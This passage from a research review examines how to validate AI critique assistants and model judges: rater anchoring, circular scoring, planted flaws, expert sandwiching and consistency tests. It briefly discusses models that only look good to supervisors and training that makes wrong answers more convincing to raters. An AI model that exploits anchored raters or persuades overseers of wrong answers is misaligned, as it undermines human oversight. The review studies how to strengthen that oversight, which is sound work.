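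The two percentages also describe different sets of answers. Raters reviewed an answer with a critique only when CriticGPT had named a problem in it, and those answers may have been worse to begin with. Suppose CriticGPT named a problem in a quarter of the answers and that quarter contained all the bad ones. If 24 per cent of that quarter were bad, then 6 per cent of all the answers were bad, and we would see both figures even if reading the critiques had no effect.

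The paper doesn't report how often CriticGPT named a problem. Because it was trained mostly on programs with bugs, it probably did so in much more than a quarter of cases, in which case the critiques themselves would explain a good part of the difference. Having second raters review the same answers without the critiques would remove this uncertainty. It would not separate exposure from persuasion, because that requires knowing whether the problems were real.

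### Agreement from a shared suggestion

Raters who read the same critique may agree more without becoming more accurate. Suppose two raters are each right 85 per cent of the time and err independently, so they agree on 75 per cent of their verdicts. Both then see the verdicts of an assistant that is also right 85 per cent of the time and errs independently of them. If each rater adopts the assistant's verdict on a random half of the items, their accuracy remains 85 per cent, but their agreement rises to 81 per cent because both repeat the assistant on a quarter of the items.

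If the assistant is right only 75 per cent of the time, agreement still rises, to 78 per cent, but accuracy falls to 80 per cent. If both raters always adopt its verdicts, they agree perfectly and are exactly as accurate as the assistant. Adding more such raters would not improve accuracy. McAleese and colleagues mention a similar risk for training, that critics may remove some of the raters' biases but introduce new and consistent ones.

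Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested it with 410 crowd workers. In the main experiment, the workers read 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York and chose which of 20 themes each excerpt contained. Some worked alone, and others saw themes suggested by the language model GPT-4. The suggestions appeared in a line of text, with or without a note that they came from AI, or were already highlighted on the form. Five workers judged each excerpt in each version.

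| Workers who had to choose a theme | GPT-4's themes they chose without suggestions | GPT-4's themes they chose with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The suggestions made workers more confident but not faster. They also changed what a researcher would conclude from the labels. By majority vote, workers without help found people "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, while workers who saw the suggestions as text found it in 19.

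Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.47 when scored against labels from workers who had judged alone, and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama's F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. The higher scores are circular because each model's suggestions had influenced the labels used to score it.

The experiment has no independent answer key, so it can't show that the workers became less accurate. The suggestions may have reminded them of themes they had overlooked. But the two models' labels matched each other with an F1 of only 0.62, while each group's labels matched those of the model it had seen more closely than that. If workers had only been recognising correct labels, both groups should have chosen similar ones, unless each model reminded them of different things. Schroeder and colleagues caution that specialists might be harder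 to influence than crowd workers.

A study of citations makes the value of such suggestions harder to judge. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human judges with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. TREC is a long-running series of search system evaluations, and in this one 45 systems wrote long answers with citations. The judges decided whether each cited passage gave full, partial or no support to the sentence that cited it. They judged 22 topics from scratch, and for 14 others they saw GPT-4o's label and could change it.

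| | Judging from scratch | Editing GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label as GPT-4o | 56% | 72% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Human says "no support", GPT-4o says "full support" | 5.9% | 6.3% |

Anchoring is an obvious explanation for the higher agreement, but the topics also differed and may have been easier. The judges rejected GPT-4o's most generous labels outright about as often as before, so most of the extra agreement came from fewer small disagreements, especially between partial and no support.

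Thakur and colleagues then had another person judge 537 disagreements from scratch. For the topics that people had judged without help, this person agreed with GPT-4o in 51 per cent of cases and with the original judge in 31 per cent. For the edited labels, the figures were 52 and 37 per cent. If the new judge was right, the original judges would often have been more accurate if they had used GPT-4o's labels.

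One of their examples supports this. An answer claimed that Taylor Swift became less naive about relationships as she matured. The cited article quotes someone saying "now she's way less naive", but the human judge found no support for the claim. GPT-4o found partial support. Thakur and colleagues report that human judges sometimes missed relevant statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. People can fail at checking, supposedly the easier task, even with the evidence in front of them.

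So greater agreement after a suggestion may reflect deference, correction or both. The new judge's verdicts are useful evidence because the judge had not been anchored by either label, but they come from only one person. That judge also reviewed only disagreements, so the study can't show how many mistakes the original judges and GPT-4o had in common.

### Human labels as a test for model judges

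Researchers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, and usually defend a model judge by showing that its scores correlate with human scores. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is weak evidence. This defense relies on convergent validity, the idea that a new measure is valid if it correlates with an existing valid measure of the same thing. It fails if the human scores are not valid, and researchers often define their criteria vaguely, give raters unclear instructions, or reuse labels that others collected for a different task.

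Chehbouni and colleagues' main example is SummEval, where experts' and crowd workers' average scores hardly correlated. SummEval's raters scored fluency from 1 to 5, based on whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three studies that tested model judges against these scores. One gave the model a different definition of fluency and a scale from 1 to 3. Another gave no definition and asked for a choice between two summaries or a score from 1 to 10. Only the third used the original definition, but it described the lowest score as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. A model judge could correlate with the human scores in these studies without measuring quite the same thing.

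Imperfect labels still carry information. If raters are right more often than not, a judge that matches them is probably better than one that doesn't. Agreement with raters is therefore useful for weeding out bad judges, but much less useful for choosing between good ones, since a critic that repeats the raters' common mistakes would score higher than one that is always right. Chehbouni and colleagues regard model judges as a valuable opportunity, but think researchers have adopted them before testing them properly.

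A more basic criticism is that some ratings may not express a stable judgement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once. One rater gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls.

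The same person's scores for similar pairs differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 per cent of cases in one collection and 36 per cent in another. Excluding the less consistent raters from the collection of harm ratings changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the problem extends to every use of human judgements as ground truth, including tests of model judges.

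Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters also gave lower harm scores. Averaging many ratings should cancel out random inconsistency, but it does not remove a bias in one direction. Better statistical models might account for such a bias, but the researchers think a response with no opinion behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording. They also report that the contradictions persist among raters who pass attention checks, which is evidence against inattention as the explanation. They say repeating every item would be too expensive, but repeating a small sample would give some warning of the problem.

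The evidence for a directional bias is not conclusive. A rater who scores every prompt at 100 is perfectly consistent and also finds everything harmful, so the link between consistency and high scores may partly come from raters who use the top of the scale. A rater who consistently misreads the instructions would also pass every test of consistency. Changing 18.6 per cent of the verdicts doesn't show that the new ones are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains unknown whether excluding inconsistent raters would improve a model. Their argument probably applies more to how much a flaw matters than to whether a summary misstates a date, which a rater can check against the source.

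*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of AI reviewers of scientific papers. Human reviewers cannot establish a paper's novelty or future importance when they make their decision, so a model that learns from their past reviews lacks ground truth in its data, its training target and its tests. Better models may make fewer factual mistakes, but they still lack that ground truth.

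To limit the power of a single judgement, Wang and colleagues propose that the person who writes a critique should not also turn it into a recommendation to reject the paper, and that someone else should first check that the critique is clear and supported by evidence. This makes it harder for an unsupported but persuasive critique to decide the outcome. It does not remove the circularity, because the second person may make the same mistake, and Wang and colleagues accept that the uncertainty will remain.

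Another proposal is to withhold the model's opinion from people until they have formed their own. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, warns that people who review a model's proposals tend to approve them, which she calls the rubber-stamp effect. But she also thinks that people who score long answers without support get tired, miss details and change their standards as they go.

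In the prototype she describes, an expert first reads some answers and notes what a good one should contain or avoid. For a question about avocados, for example, the expert might note that their popularity has led to more crime in Mexico. The model can tidy the wording and look for the point in other answers, but it can't add points of its own, so every criterion comes from a person who had not seen the model's opinion.

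This protects the criteria from anchoring, but it also gives up the main benefit of a critique assistant. An expert who overlooks a flaw will not write a criterion for it, and the model is not allowed to suggest one. As a compromise, raters could record one verdict before they see a critique and another afterwards. Researchers could then see which verdicts the critique changed, but would still need to find out whether the changes were improvements.

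## Planted flaws, better-informed judges and other outside checks

A test of a critique assistant is less circular if its labels don't depend on whether raters accept the critiques. Researchers have planted flaws in texts, used judges who know more than the raters, chosen tasks whose answers a program can check, and looked for contradictions in a judge's verdicts. All of these methods still rely partly on human judgement.

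### Planted flaws in summaries

A planted flaw is one that somebody puts into a text on purpose, so researchers know it is there without taking a vote. Saunders and colleagues used planted flaws to check their assistance experiment, in which raters criticised summaries with or without a model's suggestions. For the deliberately misleading summaries, the writers aimed for a clear error that would take a reader a long time to notice. They might contradict a hard-to-find line in the passage or leave out an important but easily overlooked detail. They then recorded the flaw as a critique, usually one per summary.

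After other raters criticised these summaries, the writers checked whether any critique covered the planted flaw and judged whether each critique was valid.

| | Raters without help | Raters with the model's critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques the writer considered valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Valid critiques per summary that made a new point | 0.18 | 0.24 |

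The first two percentages each have a standard error of 5 points, so the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance. This is good evidence that the model's suggestions drew attention to real flaws, though even with help, raters missed more than half of the planted ones. The difference in new points is small enough to be noise.

The test is weaker evidence of whether raters can tell good suggestions from bad ones, because a rater who accepted every suggestion would catch the planted flaw whenever the model's suggestions included it. The share of critiques that were valid hardly fell, which suggests that raters with help were about as discerning as raters without it. But raters with help wrote more critiques, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

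The writers, who came from the same pool as the raters, decided what to plant, whether another rater's critique made the same point, and whether the other critiques were valid. They had an advantage over the raters because they had studied the passage and knew where the flaw was. But they could plant only what they recognised as a flaw. A writer who had never heard of Minecraft would not think to leave the video game out of a summary on purpose. The test can therefore expose flaws that raters overlook, but not mistakes that the whole pool shares.

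Saunders and colleagues assumed that the recorded flaws were valid. That assumption is safe when a summary contradicts its passage, since anyone can compare the two, but less safe when a summary omits a detail, because the detail's importance is one writer's opinion.

### Planted bugs in code

McAleese and colleagues used planted bugs to train and test CriticGPT. Raters inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code. They also ran a critic on the edited program and were supposed to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

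The same rater then compared several critiques of the program, including their own description of the bug. Raters tended to score their own descriptions more generously than independent judges did. In the final tests, nobody rated their own critiques.

Raters scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it pointed out the planted bug, whether it missed any serious problem, whether it contained a trivial or invented one, and how good it was overall. They agreed much more about whether a critique named the planted bug, whose description they could see, than about the other questions. They often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary low-rated code was better overall. They agreed more when the code had a planted bug and they could read its description.

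McAleese and colleagues think the description gave raters something concrete to judge by. That is plausible, but the planted bugs were also more severe on average than the natural ones, which may have made it easier to choose between critiques. Showing the description to only some raters would separate the two explanations.

The planted bugs also differed from the natural bugs that McAleese and colleagues used for comparison, which raters had caught earlier in ChatGPT's answers. The natural bugs were easier to find, as expected, since raters had already found them once. Neither set represents the natural bugs that raters miss, which are the main reason to build a critic. The "flawless" answers that raters later re-examined with CriticGPT's help may contain such bugs, but the researchers had no independent record of the errors in them.

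Training on planted bugs affected which errors CriticGPT reported. One version did better relative to ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones, and McAleese and colleagues report that it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A critic trained on summaries with swapped names could similarly become good at finding swapped names and stop mentioning confusing paragraphs.

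Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. The raters who chose the bugs were looking for ones a model would miss, which should have favoured the humans. However, a reviewer can also catch more bugs by making more claims. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented ones. A test with planted flaws therefore needs a separate count of false claims, and someone has to identify those without an answer key.

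Some of this procedure also works for prose. An editor can add a flaw to an essay and record it before anyone judges a critique of the essay. Raters then only have to decide whether the critique names that flaw, and they are likely to agree. McAleese and colleagues also trained models to tell altered programs from unaltered ones, partly to make sure the edits left no obvious traces. A similar check would be useful for essays, where the style of a clumsy insertion may make it noticeable.

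Planted flaws are less certain to be real in prose than in code. A program that returns the wrong output has a bug whatever its reviewers think, but removing a sentence from an essay may even improve it. A recorded flaw in prose is as certain as a bug only when something other than the editor's opinion, such as the source text, can confirm it.

### Planted errors in papers and worked solutions

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5, to insert errors into papers accepted by a machine learning conference. Each model first listed a paper's main claims, then altered one or more passages to undermine one of them. Such an error is closer to a weak argument than a swapped name is, because the altered passage has to make sense in context while no longer supporting the claim.

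Xi and colleagues then discarded errors that were too easy to find. In the last step, they had the model that planted each error search the altered paper, and removed the error if the model found it. After all the filters, 39 per cent of Gemini's errors and 7 per cent of GPT 5's remained. The final collection has 713 altered papers with one planted error each. Some papers appear twice, once with an error from each model.

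Filtering for difficulty may increase the share of planted "errors" that aren't errors, because a change that does no harm to the paper is also hard to identify as an error. Xi and colleagues checked 118 of the planted errors by hand and considered 110 (93 per cent) valid. Most of the other eight restated an assumption or drew attention to a limitation that the paper already had.

For a closer check, three graduate-level machine learning researchers examined errors in 29 papers, with two of them judging each paper. They agreed completely about which errors were valid, but disagreed in 32 of 285 cases (11 per cent, alpha of 0.73) when judging whether each of five models had found the valid errors. An error may affect several passages, so two people can differ over whether a model that quoted one of those passages had found the error.

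Xi and colleagues used an automatic method to score the models on the whole collection. It matched the researchers' verdict in 246 of the 253 cases where they agreed with each other. That rate probably overstates how well the method would match people in general, because it leaves out the 32 cases that people found hard to judge.

Another problem is that a model gets no credit for reporting a real mistake that a paper's reviewers missed, because only planted errors count. Xi and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers to reduce this risk and let models name up to ten passages. GPT 5, the best of the five models, included the planted error among its passages for 39 per cent of the altered papers and ranked it first for 9 per cent. Some of its other choices could have been real flaws.

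*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) uses errors from several sources so as not to depend entirely on planted ones. Its datasets contain long solutions to difficult questions, with expert notes on what is wrong. The table shows how often human experts named the recorded error when they did the same task as the models.

| Subject | Source of the flawed text | Errors that experts named |
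|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Models' own mistakes on difficult exam questions | 34% |
| Science | Flawed solutions written by experts | not measured |
| Mathematics | Flawed solutions written by models | not measured |
| Programming | Arguments about whether a program is correct | 60% |
| Programming, right verdict for the wrong reason | A subset of these arguments | 26% |

The medical errors are the most natural, but their labels depend heavily on opinion. An exam's answer key can show that a solution reached the wrong diagnosis, but not which step went wrong, so Recchia and colleagues relied on clinicians to identify the step. A single clinician who read the solutions without the notes named the recorded error only about a third of the time, and may have missed the error or blamed a different step in the other cases. The experts confirmed only 222 of the 319 medical items as unambiguous and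 ready to use.

Planting an error doesn't fully settle where it is. For the science and mathematics questions, Recchia and colleagues gave a model both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the author's for 79 per cent of the science solutions and 91 per cent of the mathematics solutions. Many of the mismatches may reflect real ambiguity about where a solution goes wrong, but another model compared the descriptions and may have made mistakes.

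The last row of the table, on arguments that correctly call a program right or wrong but give a faulty reason, matters most for critiques. A critique can fail in the same way, by rejecting a bad essay for a flaw it doesn't have. A rater who only asks whether the essay is bad would accept the critique. Experts named the recorded problem in about a quarter of these arguments, and the best model did so in 40 per cent. Recchia and colleagues suspect such cases are partly ambiguous as well as difficult.

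They also found that a model could judge a whole solution correctly without finding its error. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as stronger models at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at saying what was wrong. Scoring overall verdicts therefore can't replace checking the critique itself.

### Better-informed judges

Another way to avoid depending on raters is to take the labels from people who know more or have more time. Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment of this kind in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers call it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of less expert people and that of experts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. The less expert people understand the task but lack some of the skill or knowledge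 it requires, and they try to do it reliably with the model's help. The experts take no part until the end, when they assess the result against what they could have achieved themselves.

For critiques, ordinary raters would judge a medical summary with an assistant's help, and doctors would supply the labels. If the help is useful, the raters' verdicts should move towards the doctors'. Researchers could also create the gap in knowledge themselves by giving raters ten minutes with a story and the better-informed judges a day, or by letting only the judges see the whole text.

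Better-informed judges can help even if they make some mistakes. In the earlier example, a fifth of the items mislead most raters, and a critic that repeats the common mistake outscores one that is always right. Suppose the judges are misled by only a quarter of those items and make no other mistakes. Against their labels, the critic that is always right scores 95 per cent and the other scores 85 per cent. In general, the better critic scores higher as long as the judges avoid more than half of the mistakes that the raters share.

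Without an answer key, it is hard to tell whether experts avoid that many errors. Bowman and colleagues used two sets of difficult questions that already had answer keys. People who questioned a language model in conversation answered more accurately than the model alone or people working without it. This is encouraging, but because the right answers were already known, the experiment didn't test whether experts can supply reliable labels for open-ended text.

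More recent work applies the design to a document that has no answer key. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a user who knows little about software development works with a model to write a program specification, which an expert then evaluates. The expert takes no part in the writing, which protects the evaluation from anchoring, but the evaluation still depends on the expert's opinion.

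For summaries, *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) recommends getting baseline labels from language experts who have had the same training as the other raters. If the two groups still disagree, perhaps because the text is about computer science, a model could explain the technical terms or point out flaws. The shared training is risky, because the two groups may then agree because they both learned the trainers' conventions.

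A commenter on Cotra's post objected that the most likely failure is still a model that only looks good to its human supervisors. Better-informed judges reduce this problem but can't remove it, since a persuasive enough critique might mislead them too. These judges also disagree with each other. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study often disagreed when one of them rejected a critique.

### Tasks with a tested answer

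McAleese and colleagues also tried their critics on competition programming problems, each with tests for checking solutions. They had ChatGPT attempt difficult problems many times, until they had pairs in which one solution passed the tests and the other failed. Raters saw both solutions, each with a model's critique, and had 20 minutes to decide which was correct without running the code.

The critiques did not significantly help people reach the right answer, which is the purpose of a critique assistant. The same paper's more favourable results measure how often critics found planted bugs or how much raters liked the critiques. An assistant could do well on both measures without improving anyone's final judgement.

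The critic was also an early version, and it wrote only one critique of each solution, while finding the solutions had taken many attempts. McAleese and colleagues suspect that this difference in effort explains the result, but they didn't test whether more effort by the critic would have changed it. The result therefore shows that good scores on planted bugs don't guarantee better judgements, but it doesn't show that critiques are useless for hard problems.

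The label still depends on who wrote the tests, since a wrong program can pass if no test includes an input on which it fails. But people's opinions of the critique don't affect the label, however persuasive the critique is.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether a model's reasoning helps people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Nineteen undergraduates each judged 16 answers to competition-level mathematics problems, eight with the model's reasoning and eight without it. They judged 83.6 per cent correctly without the reasoning and 80.9 per cent with it, a difference of about four judgements out of 152, which chance could easily explain. The students had passed a mathematics test and could work out many of the problems themselves, so the reasoning could do little to help them.

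Three language models did the same task as raters. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was 55 per cent without the reasoning and 85 per cent with it. When they could reason first, they reached 85 per cent even without seeing it. An explanation seems to help mainly judges who can't or don't reason through the task themselves. Critique assistants might likewise help hurried raters more than careful ones.

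Zhu and colleagues also propose a score that a judge can't raise simply by trusting the model. They sort the answers into four groups, depending on whether the answer is right and whether a rater who saw it alone judged it correctly. They then average the accuracy of raters who saw the reasoning across the groups:

$$v_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TP}}\right)$$

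Here $v_{\text{FP}}$ is accuracy on wrong answers that the first rater accepted, and $v_{\text{TN}}$ is accuracy on wrong answers that the first rater rejected. The other two terms cover right answers that the first rater rejected ($v_{\text{FN}}$) or accepted ($v_{\text{TP}}$). If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, a rater who accepts everything is also right 90 per cent of the time, but scores only 0.5, because the two terms for wrong answers are 0 and the two for right answers are 1.

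The same score would suit critique assistants if "the answer is right" were replaced with "the text has the flaw". The most informative term would be accuracy on sound texts that an unaided rater had passed. If the critiques lowered this accuracy, they would be leading raters to see flaws that don't exist, which counting planted flaws alone would never reveal.

Training a model to please people may make its mistakes harder to catch. Zhu and colleagues followed two families of models through their training and used language models as raters. On simple arithmetic problems, they looked at wrong answers that had already misled a rater who saw them without an explanation. Training one of the models on preferences reduced the raters' accuracy on these answers from 0.72 to 0.60. The researchers suggest that the training made wrong answers sound more convincing. Rewriting the explanations in a clearer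 style did not consistently help, but on factual questions, adding corrections from a stronger model that had checked each claim did. The explanations defended answers instead of criticising them, so these results are only indirect evidence about critiques, but they support the idea that a critique should give raters evidence they don't already have.

Saunders and colleagues suggest that future experiments use harder tasks with more objective answers, such as coding, mathematics, cryptic crosswords and questions about whole books. Success on these tasks would be reassuring, but a critic that finds errors in proofs may still judge essays poorly.

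### Consistency without human labels

If a judge's verdicts contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, so researchers can detect some errors without knowing the right answer. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this idea to test language models that compare answers. For each of 650 questions, they collected six answers and had the judge compare all 15 pairs twice, reversing the order of the two answers the second time, which gave 30 verdicts per question.

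Their first measure is the share of pairs for which the judge's preference depends on the order:

$$\text{instability} = \frac{\text{pairs with conflicting verdicts}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The second measure is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking fits all three preferences.

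Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of 13 models, gave conflicting verdicts on 7 per cent of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and on 25 per cent when all six answers came from the same model. In the second case, an average of 4.1 of its 30 verdicts per question would have had to change to make them all consistent. If the answers have a true ranking, at least 14 per cent of its verdicts were therefore wrong. Nearly all of these contradictions were between two verdicts on the same pair, not circular preferences.

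A consistency test gives a minimum error rate but no maximum, so a judge that passes may still be wrong every time. A judge that always prefers the longer answer never contradicts itself, so it gets a perfect score even if the shorter answer is usually better. The critic that repeats raters' common mistake could also get a perfect score.

The minimum also holds only if there is a true ranking. With two summaries like those of the wedding dress post, there may be no fact about which is better. A judge whose preference between them changes is inconsistent, but hasn't necessarily made a mistake about either flaw.

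Feng and colleagues argue that consistency is nevertheless a good guide to accuracy. Across the 13 models, their measures correlated with error rates on two existing tests at 0.79 to 0.89. Those error rates came from labelled answers, and people had supplied the labels for at least one of the tests, so the evidence for this label-free method depends on labels. The correlation may also arise mostly because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate, so it doesn't show that the more consistent of two equally strong judges is more often right.

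It is also easy to make judges more consistent without making them more accurate. Feng and colleagues had judges write criteria for each question once and use them for every pair of answers, which reduced conflicting verdicts by 16 per cent. This probably stopped the judges from changing their standards between comparisons. But a fixed rule to prefer longer answers would reduce the conflicts even more.

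They also had 20 graduate students compare answers and found conflicting verdicts for 15 per cent of the easier pairs and 33 per cent of the harder ones. They treat this as evidence that human judgement is inconsistent, but different students judged the two orders of each pair, so two people with stable but different tastes would also have produced conflicts. The students' figures therefore measure disagreement between people, while the models' figures measure how often a model's own verdicts conflict.

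A similar test for critiques would show the same judge two opposite claims at different times. If the judge accepts both "the summary should mention the video game" and "the summary is complete without the video game", at least one verdict is wrong. A judge who always accepts only the second claim passes the test, even if that verdict is wrong.

### Checks for different kinds of flaw

The best check depends on the flaw. The table leaves out consistency tests because they assess the judge and can't confirm any particular flaw in a text.

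| Flaw | Planting it | Asking better-informed judges | Testing an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text contradicts its source | Reliable, because the source settles it | Reliable if they can point to the line | Possible if a question depends on the fact |
| The text leaves something out | The gap is certain, its importance is not | They notice more gaps but may overrate them | Shows whether the gap misleads readers on that question |
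| The argument is weak | Works for a definite error in a step | Often necessary, but they may disagree | Misses bad arguments for true conclusions |
| The prose is confusing | The change is certain, its effect is not | They may understand it too easily | Shows whether readers understood |
| The style is clichéd | Depends on the planter's taste | Depends on the judges' taste | No obvious test |

Contradictions are the easiest case. Krishna and colleagues could establish definitively whether an altered clause contradicted the story by comparing the two. The main remaining uncertainty is whether the planted contradictions resemble the ones that models produce.

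Planted omissions also need a test of whether the missing detail matters. Researchers could remove a detail from a summary and ask readers a question that depends on it. If readers of the Minecraft summary say the story takes place in a medieval kingdom, while readers of the full story say it takes place in a video game, the omission has misled the summary's readers. Someone still has to decide that the question is worth asking. This is less of a problem with practical instructions, because a missing step matters if people who follow the instructions fail.

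Weak arguments are harder to check. An editor can plant an invalid step, as the models in Xi and colleagues' study did, but many weak arguments contain no false step and instead rely on thin evidence or ignore an obvious alternative. Testing the conclusion doesn't help if it happens to be true, and the experts in Recchia and colleagues' study rarely named the recorded problem in such arguments. Judges with relevant knowledge are probably the best available check. They should explain their verdicts separately, so researchers can see whether they object to the same step.

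Confusing prose is an unusual flaw because expertise can make it harder to notice. Someone who has read *Far from the Madding Crowd* knows which farm Bathsheba decides to manage, and may not notice that a summary of the novel mentions the farm without introducing it. A reader who doesn't know the novel is a better judge. A researcher can ask several such readers whose farm it is, and their answers are better evidence of whether the summary is clear than their opinions of it.
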